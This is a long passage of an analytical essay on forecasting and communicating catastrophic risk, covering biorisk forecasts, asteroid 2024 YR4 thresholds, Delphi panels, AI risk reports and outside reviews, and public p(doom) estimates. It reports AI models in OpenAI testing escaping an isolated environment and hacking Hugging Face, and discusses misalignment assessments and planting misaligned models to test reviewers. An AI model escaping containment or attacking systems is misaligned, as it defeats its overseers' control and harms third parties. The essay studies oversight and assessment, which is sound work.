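*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 0.3% annual baseline, compared risk with and without safeguards. Experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. With safeguards in the same scenario, it was 0.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Under these safeguards, AI companies would have to stop users from getting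 around their models' restrictions, and the law would require companies that make genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two-thirds, to 0.4%. Comparing that figure with the 0.3% baseline would make them look harmful, because the baseline does not assume that AI has this ability. The forecast covers the safeguards as a package, so a funder who can support only one doesn't know which to choose. Researchers could help by asking for four forecasts: with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. They should also calculate the reduction for each expert before taking the median, since the difference between two medians need not match the reduction that a typical expert expects.

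Estimating how much a grant reduces risk requires estimating both the policy's effect and how much the grant changes the policy's chance of being adopted. If a grant funds a campaign that raises the chance of a screening law by two percentage points, and the law would lower the annual risk by 0.5 percentage points, the campaign lowers the expected annual risk by 0.01 percentage points.

Small changes in probability are hard to judge. Somebody who puts the risk from AI at 5% may not know whether a research programme would reduce it to 4.9% or 4.99%. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because people judge only which of two programmes would lower the risk more, and how many times more. A person who exaggerates every reduction by the same factor still gives the right ratio.

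Paired comparisons also expose inconsistencies. If somebody thinks programme A is three times as effective as B, and B four times as effective as C, then A should be 12 times as effective as C. If they say five, at least one of the answers needs revising. Comparing every pair among ten programmes takes 45 questions, though researchers can give each person a subset. The results show the programmes' relative effectiveness, but not whether even the best is worth its cost. Judging that requires an estimate of the absolute reduction in risk from at least one programme.

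### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also ask which future events would change their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. A conditional tree starts with the probability a person currently gives a final outcome, then branches on whether certain earlier events happen. Each branch ends with the probability the person would give that outcome if events followed that branch.

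The study's final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, as defined in the XPT. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that would greatly change it and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. They chose the best event, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria. Eight sceptical superforecasters answered all of them quickly, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

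To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured the value of information, meaning how much a person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. Let $U$ be extinction and $c$ the earlier event. For a change in credence from $p$ to $q$, the measure uses

$$D(q,p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero if the credence stays the same and grows as the change gets larger. The value of information is the average over the two possible answers:

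$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c), P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c), P(U)\big)$$

An event scores highly only if it would change the person's mind and has a reasonable chance of happening. To compare people with different starting points, the researchers divided the score by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer settled whether extinction will happen.

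One question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. If it did not happen, the probability would fall to about 0.05%. The value of information is approximately

$$0.005 \times 0.367 + 0.995 \times 0.00015 \approx 0.0020$$

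The maximum score for somebody who starts with an estimate of 0.1% is about 0.0079, so the question would resolve about 25% of this person's uncertainty. The group gave a 53% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but its estimates of extinction hardly changed when it assumed this would happen, so that question scored only 0.14%.

Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. However, the sample was tiny. The question about voting and movement had the highest score for 2030, averaging 3.55% across the eight superforecasters, but without one person's score of 25% the average would have been about 0.5%. The experts and superforecasters also valued different evidence. The experts' most informative question was whether AI with broad human-level abilities that reliably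 did what people intended would exist by 2070. It scored 14.7% among the experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters, who gave more weight to actual harm.

A tree can include events that signal danger without causing it, as a falling barometer signals a storm, so preventing an informative event would not necessarily reduce the risk. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend a later stage of "risk mitigation forecasts", in which people estimate how much different policies would lower the risk and what they would cost.

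Nor is information useful to a funder just because it changes a credence. It has to be able to change a decision. Suppose programme A is certain to lower the risk by 0.05 points. Programme B has a 20% chance of lowering it by 0.2 points and otherwise does nothing, so its expected reduction is 0.04 points. Without more information, the funder should choose A. If a study could reveal in advance whether B works, the funder would choose B in the 20% of cases where it does and A in the rest, for an expected reduction of

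$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.08 \text{ points}$$

The study adds 0.03 points. If reductions are proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to 37.5% of the budget on the study and do at least as well as by choosing A straight away. But if B could never do better than A, the study would be worth nothing, however much people learned from it about B.

In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to large language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw both the results and each other's answers. They thought the probability of an outbreak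 would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills. The value of paying to repeat the trial depends on whether a doubling would lead anyone to fund different safeguards.

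## Agreeing on estimates and thresholds for joint action

Suppose three governments are considering a joint programme against engineered pandemics. They estimate the chance that such a pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century at 0.5%, 3% and 20%. If each government considers the programme worth its cost at any probability above 0.2%, they can all support it without settling whose estimate is best. They only need to agree that the probability is at least 0.5%.

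An upper bound is more useful when somebody wants permission to do something risky. If a laboratory may run an experiment only when the chance of disaster is below one in a million, two regulators can both approve it even if one estimates the chance at one in a billion and the other at one in 10 million.

Bounds don't help when the break-even probability lies between the parties' estimates. If the pandemic programme is worthwhile only above 5%, the government that estimates 20% will want it and the other two won't. A group's shared lower bound also can't be higher than that of its most sceptical member. In the XPT, a policy to prevent extinction from AI that breaks even at 0.2% would satisfy both the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and the median AI expert, at 3%. But if the decision had to be unanimous, any of the superforecasters who gave 0.12% or less could block it.

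The governments could also adopt a placeholder estimate of 3% so that planners can start working out how many protective masks to store. The planners should repeat their calculation with 0.3% and 30%. The placeholder is good enough if the number of masks hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, the governments still have to resolve their disagreement about the estimate.

An action threshold is a probability, agreed in advance, that triggers a stated action. The governments might agree to pay for a new vaccine if a joint panel puts the risk above 1%. The most sceptical government can sign because it doesn't expect to have to pay. However, all three must trust the panel's calculation, or a government that dislikes the result can dispute it when payment is due.

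### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) have had agreed thresholds for action on asteroids since February 2017. IAWN, a collaboration of observatories and space institutions, issues warnings. SMPAG, which brings together 20 space agencies according to the Global Challenges Foundation, considers missions to study or deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives the rules and the reasons for them.

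| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Planning on the ground begins | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% threshold for warnings was a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. SMPAG also wanted a figure that governments and individuals could understand. Planning on the ground starts at 10% because by then astronomers can predict more precisely where the asteroid might hit. Planning for missions starts earlier because spacecraft take years to prepare.

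Astronomers using a telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Observatories around the world sent their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, and three groups in the United States and Europe calculated the probability of an impact on 22 December 2032. When the probability was about 0.5% and rising, the groups compared their results and looked for the sources of any differences, such as which measurements each had rejected as unreliable, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's minutes of a 4 February meeting (IAWN, 2025). The network told a United Nations subcommittee that it began to prepare its official warning only after all three groups agreed that the probability had passed 1% (IAWN, 2025).

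| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 21 February | Below 1% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The warning, the first under the 1% rule, went out on 29 January to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passed it on to member states. IAWN withdrew it on 24 February in its *Final Notification* (2025), which reported no significant chance of an impact in the next century.

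2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city, but it was far too small to be an existential threat. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put its size at 40 to 90 metres and expected blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the point of impact, an area of about one part in 65,000 of the Earth's surface. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in March 2025, astronomers estimated its diameter at 60 metres, give or take 7. Further observations by the telescope in February 2026 ruled out a collision with the Moon, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

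The early calculations could have been correct even though the estimate rose to 3.1% and then suddenly fell. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 80 times as long as the Earth is wide, with every position equally likely. If the Earth is somewhere on the line, the chance of an impact is 1/80, or about 1.3%. Better measurements shorten the line. If it shrinks to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost zero.

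The astronomers expected something like this, and wrote in the first warning that the probability might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%. The bound on changes of mind for sceptics about AI also applies here. If the probability is 1.3% today and the calculation is sound, the chance of it ever reaching 10% is at most 1.3/10, or 13%. If astronomers issue every warning at exactly 1%, about 99 out of 100 of those asteroids will miss.

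SMPAG used judgement in applying its own threshold. 2024 YR4 seems to have met the criteria for planning a mission, because the possible impact was less than eight years away and the asteroid was bright enough to count as larger than 50 metres. But the group met on 31 January and decided that it was too early to start. Waiting was reasonable because there were two more months of observations to come. The network had also planned for the case in which the impact probability was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April. It would then have sent governments a further notice with the last known figure, since nobody expected to see the asteroid again until June 2028.

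### Why the asteroid rule worked

The rule worked because the observatories shared their data, the three groups used an accepted method and checked one another's results, and everyone had agreed on the threshold almost eight years earlier, so nobody could choose it after seeing the estimate.

It was also an easy test, because the rule required little more than sending a notice. If the probability of impact had reached 10%, planning on the ground would have begun for a strip from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. Governments might then have argued about who should pay for a deflection, and whether a failed attempt could move the impact from one country to another. The events of 2025 give no evidence of how they would have settled those questions.

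A fixed threshold of this kind is also poorly suited to existential risk. The 1% rule applies to every asteroid above 10 metres, however large. An asteroid with a 0.9% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone would not require a warning, although the expected number of deaths would be about 70 million. Astronomers would tell people anyway, and the three groups publish their figures. But a similar rule for other hazards would need a threshold that falls as the possible harm grows.

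Other hazards lack at least one of the conditions that made the rule work. Fouchier and his critics used the same simple model of laboratory-made influenza and still disagreed by a factor of millions, so a pandemic threshold based on that model would not have settled their dispute. For nuclear war, governments keep some incidents secret, and there is no accepted way to turn a near miss into a probability. Climate scientists share their data and have an established procedure for assessing it, but governments have set their goals in degrees of warming and have not agreed on a probability of catastrophe that would trigger a particular policy. For AI, companies hold much of the data, and there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of catastrophe from it.

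### The Delphi method

Where there is no accepted calculation, parties can agree to rely on a panel of experts instead. Beard and colleagues think researchers on existential risk should make more use of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the early years of the Cold War. A typical Delphi study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write a question with a defined event and deadline.
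2. Each expert answers alone, giving a number or a range and the reasons for it.
3. The organisers send everybody a summary, usually the median, the spread of the answers and the main arguments, without names.
4. The experts answer again. Those far from the median may have to explain why.
5. The organisers repeat the third and fourth steps until the answers stop moving or a fixed number of rounds is over. They then report the final median and the remaining spread.

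Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment. The summaries also let people learn from each other. For example, an engineer who has never thought about food storage may read an agronomist's argument and revise their estimate of deaths after a nuclear war.

But people may also move towards the median simply because it is the median. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. They see only the numbers, and each moves halfway to the median of 2%. Their new estimates are 1.05%, 1.5%, 2%, 3.5% and 16%. The gap between the highest and the lowest has halved, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

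This helps with coordination because the panel can now agree that the risk is at least 1%, which might be enough to justify a joint programme. Before the second round, it could agree only on at least 0.1%. But the higher bound is no better as evidence than the first set of answers. The mean has also fallen from 7.6% to 4.8%. If the expert who said 30% knew something the others did not, the panel has lost some of its best information.

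Convergence can improve accuracy if the people who know least change their estimates most, which is plausible when they know that they know least. Organisers can check why answers converged by asking everyone who changes an answer which argument led them to do so. They should also publish the first-round answers beside the final ones, so that a government that wants a figure everyone will accept can use the final median, and someone who wants to know how much the experts initially disagreed can look at the first round. The pressure to agree is not always strong. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, eight weeks of argument hardly changed either side's views.

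### Calibrated words

The IPCC has to describe climate risks in words that scientists and nearly every government will accept. Its scale of calibrated words has seven phrases. The middle one, "about as likely as not", covers probabilities from 33% to 66%. Above it, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" means at least 90% and "virtually certain" means at least 99%. Below it, "unlikely" means no more than 33%, "very unlikely" no more than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%.

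If one scientist puts a risk at 2% and another at 9%, both can sign a report that calls it "very unlikely". Rowe and Beard add that words can express uncertainty without the large error bars that put policymakers off. The IPCC also rates its confidence in each finding separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. This helps to distinguish a wide range that reflects ignorance from one that remains after a great deal of research. For example, scientists have tried for a century to narrow the range for climate sensitivity and still can't rule out a value above 6°C, a possibility Rowe and Beard think people should take very seriously.

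Readers often turn such a range back into a single number, partly because, as Rowe and Beard note, it is hard to calculate an expected cost from an imprecise probability. If warming on this scale would do $100 trillion of damage, an economist who takes the middle of the "very unlikely" range uses 5% and gets an expected loss of $5 trillion. A more cautious economist uses 10% and gets $10 trillion, and a minister who understands the phrase to mean "it won't happen" gets zero. The IPCC's scientists agreed on the phrase but produced none of these numbers, and the disagreement reappeared when people tried to use it.

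Calibrated words are also hard to combine. A disaster might require two independent steps, each rated "likely". If each step has a 66% chance, the chance of both is about 44%, which is "about as likely as not" on the same scale, but it rises to about 90% if each has a 95% chance.

Authors can avoid some of this by checking whether the decision is the same at both ends of the range. If a sea wall is worth building at any probability above 0.01%, the exact number hardly matters. If it is worth building only above 4%, "very unlikely" is too vague to settle the decision, and authors would do better to say whether they think the probability is above or below 4%.

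### Thresholds for AI

Shared probability thresholds are rare in AI. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. A model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

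The law covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, without giving a probability. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths counts. A global catastrophe would also involve about 16 million times as many deaths as the law's minimum. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a virus is easier than estimating the chance that somebody will make one. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and respond differently.

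Companies tend to describe overall risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The Japanese news site ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against human intentions, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

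It is hard to tell how large this change is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the August rating, claims that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%, both of which the IPCC's scale allows. If both put the chance of successful mitigation at 60%, the first concludes that the risk is at most 0.4% and the second that it is at most 4%. Both readers accept the report's claims, but they could disagree about whether the risk exceeds a 1% threshold.

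METR, which tests AI systems, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

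These conclusions are compatible. Suppose you start with a 20% credence that the risk is high. An assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. After it reports "low", your credence that the risk is high should be

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 14\%$$

Low risk is still your best guess, but the assessment has barely changed your credence. If it missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same result would reduce your credence in a high risk to about 1.3%. A government that wanted to act whenever the chance of a high risk exceeded 10% would act after the weaker assessment but not after the stronger one.

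METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold. The company has an early warning threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, which could speed up AI progress and leave less time for safety work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold.

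The August report also includes an updated threshold. Anthropic writes the threshold, judges whether its models have reached it and bears much of the burden if they have, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or avoids an inconvenient result. Revising a threshold can still be sensible, since people understand a new technology better after working with it. With the asteroid 2024 YR4, three groups calculated the probability of impact. They had not created the risk, and they could not have changed the 1% threshold on their own.

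### Incentives to shade an estimate

A threshold gives people a reason to shade their estimates, which means to report a slightly different number from the one they believe. Suppose a company's best estimate of a risk is 1.1%, and an estimate above 1% would oblige it to delay a product. It might report 0.9%. The Brier score barely discourages this, because the expected penalty grows only by the square of the difference:

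$$(0.011 - 0.009)^2 = 0.000004$$

A delay could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If honest estimates range from 0.5% to 2%, nobody can show that 0.9% is false. The company's staff may bias the estimate downward without noticing, just by checking the assumptions that raise it more carefully than the ones that lower it. This is even easier if the threshold is a word such as "low".

People who want the action have the opposite incentive. Suppose ten assessors each believe that a risk is 0.8% and the threshold is 1%. If the rule uses the mean of their estimates, one assessor can trigger the action alone by reporting 10%, which raises the mean to 1.72%. If the rule uses the median, the result stays at 0.8%, and at least five of the ten would have to exaggerate to bring it above 1%. However, the median would also stay at 0.8% if the lone high estimate were correct.

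Several thresholds that each trigger a small response are safer than one that triggers a large response. If a company must add monitoring at 0.5%, limit access to the model at 1% and delay its release at 2%, lowering the estimate from 1.1% to 0.9% frees it only from limiting access. Under a single rule that required everything at 1%, the same change would free it from all three measures. The asteroid system also uses separate thresholds, with a warning at 1% and planning on the ground at 10%.

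Independent assessors can make it harder for a company to shade its estimate in other ways. They can make their own estimate before seeing the company's, to avoid anchoring on it, and examine the raw data as well as the company's summary. They can also ask the company to hide a deliberately misaligned model among ordinary ones, to measure how often their assessment misses a real problem. If they find the misaligned model in only four out of ten such tests, a clean result is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

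Outside review has already had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This is some evidence that it does not always understate risk, since a company that did would have had little reason to make the change.

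However, the assessors have depended on the company's permission. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. In November METR had much more access. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

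Alongside the November review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. Astronomers don't face this difficulty, because publishing data on an asteroid's orbit doesn't make an impact more likely.

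A second group of assessors with the same access could check the redacted evidence without making it public, much as three groups calculated the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4. Assessors may also adjust their conclusions in a company's favour if it can refuse to invite them back. A law would remove much of that pressure if it gave assessors a right of access and let someone other than the company choose and pay them.

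## Stating a probability to the public

Most people who see a probability of human extinction in a headline can't ask what it means, as members of an expert panel can, and they may see only the number. Publishing an estimate can therefore mislead people even when the estimate is sound. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had probably thought for some time that AI might kill everyone. In September 2026 he posted a probability on X, and journalists around the world repeated it.

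### September 2026

AI risk was already in the news. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. That month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow the automation of AI research, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

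On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger responded that Coxon was right, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. CBS News dates Hubinger's first post to 9 September, but Ali (2026) described it on Substack at 04:24 UTC that day, when it was still the evening of 8 September in California.

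Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, said on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that the figure of 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to give a sensible one, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

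Hinton's remarks are consistent with each other, since someone who doesn't know how to estimate a risk can still think that nobody has the evidence to call it tiny. But if he doesn't know how to estimate the risk, he has little reason to prefer 10% to 3% or 30%. His answer is closer to a wide range starting above 1% than to an independent estimate of 10%, especially as the presenter had suggested that number to him.

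On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down when their safeguards can't keep pace. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him.

Several polls followed. In a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September, 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI down would be good and 13% said it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about AI as a potential threat to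 human survival.

### What the number caused

The number clearly affected news coverage. Journalists put it in headlines, and the Newsnight presenter asked Hinton about it. There is much less evidence that it changed public opinion or led companies to call for a slower pace.

The companies' calls had begun months earlier. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development in early June, Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down, and Amodei had signed the July letter. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months" and discussed the Hugging Face attack at length. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the question "in recent weeks".

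Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of the essay. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agrees with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". None of these accounts quotes Amodei or Altman giving Hubinger's 10% as a reason. The essay contained a detailed plan, including independent evaluators inside every leading company and coordination with China, so Amodei had probably started work on it before Hubinger's post.

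The polls are hard to interpret because most of them have no earlier version for comparison. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Politico's figure eleven months later was 63%, but the questions were different, so the 10-point difference may not reflect a rise in concern. Politico's 63% combined the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Somebody who puts the risk at 5% might call it "moderate" but wouldn't call the destruction of humanity "likely".

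Reuters/Ipsos did ask one question both before and after Hubinger's post. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1277} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{1277}} \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

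A rise of 3 points could therefore easily be chance. Even if it was real, many things other than the stated probability could have caused it. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Coxon's post, which contained no probability, had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

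An experiment could measure the effect of the number itself. Researchers would show one random group a warning like Coxon's and a second group the same warning with "more than 10%" added, then ask both groups the same questions. Any difference beyond chance would come from the number, whereas the September polls cannot separate its effect from that of everything else people had read that month.

### The case against exchanging numbers

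Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. He says people often make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or improve their reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that had come true.

Harford also argues that an accurate forecast can leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. A large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to know that customers would be buying laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could not use even a correct 10% estimate of extinction from AI to decide whether to worry most about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or systems that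 resist being shut down.

On Newsnight, at least, the 10% did start a conversation. The presenter went on to ask Hinton how AI could kill everyone, and he talked about viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people. Harford's worry applies better to lists of famous people's estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% for Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei. Scribner also warns that the figures may not be comparable, because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

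In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is close to the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%.

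The example shows that people can attach very different meanings to the same percentage. But the experts bewildered by Khan's remark noticed the difference only because she gave a number. If she had just called herself an optimist, they might have assumed she agreed with them. She may also have meant that she was optimistic compared with other people who worry about AI, in which case 15% was a reasonable figure.

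### Numbers as signals

People also draw conclusions about whoever publishes a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Others suspect a commercial motive. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026 and Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* mentions the suspicion that big AI companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors.

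People can also have a motive to give low numbers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a 0% chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton replied that Huang has a large financial interest in selling more chips.

A warning is better evidence of what somebody believes if it costs them something. Suppose you think it equally likely that an AI researcher does or doesn't believe the risk is above 10%. If 60% of the researchers who believe it would say so in a post, and 30% of the others would say the same for attention, then a post should raise your credence that the researcher believes it to

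$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.3} \approx 67\%$$

If 4% of employees who believe their own warnings would resign over them, but only 0.4% of those who don't, a resignation should raise your credence that an employee is sincere from 50% to about 91%. Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, which makes a financial motive for his warning less likely. Hubinger kept his job, but publicly saying that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence could have hurt his career. Coxon's loss and Hubinger's risk are evidence that their warnings were sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong about the danger.

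### What a number adds to a warning

Other researchers supported the warning without giving a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers could take this as agreement with Hubinger and miss a tenfold difference between the two men's estimates, because "meaningful" could describe a 2% risk or a 40% one, and losing control of AI is not the same event as extinction.

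Huang gave a probability of 0% and Hinton replied with 10–20%, so the two clearly disagree about something. It is less clear what, because Huang was talking about the destruction of the world by 2030, while Hinton was talking about catastrophic harm and gave no deadline. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2035 might accept both figures. Still, readers who compare the figures can see that they need to ask what probability each man would give for the same outcome by the same date.

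Other people can also track a number over time. If Hubinger gave 3% in 2028, they could ask him what had changed. This works only if the deadline stays fixed, because somebody who says "10% within the next decade" every year is describing a different decade. An estimate of 10% by September 2036 should fall to $1 - 0.9^{0.5}$, or about 5%, after five safe years if the risk is the same every year. If it doesn't fall, the forecaster must have become more worried about the years that remain.

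Finally, numbers let outsiders see how much more dangerous insiders think one risk is than another. Coxon wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous as AI, but not by how much. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. Somebody who accepted both that and Hubinger's figure would think AI at least 100 times as dangerous over a decade as nuclear war is over a century. That would explain why they might support measures against AI that they would consider excessive against nuclear weapons. Hubinger gave no figure for nuclear war, so the comparison may not match his view.

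### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

People can also issue a joint warning without stating a probability. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

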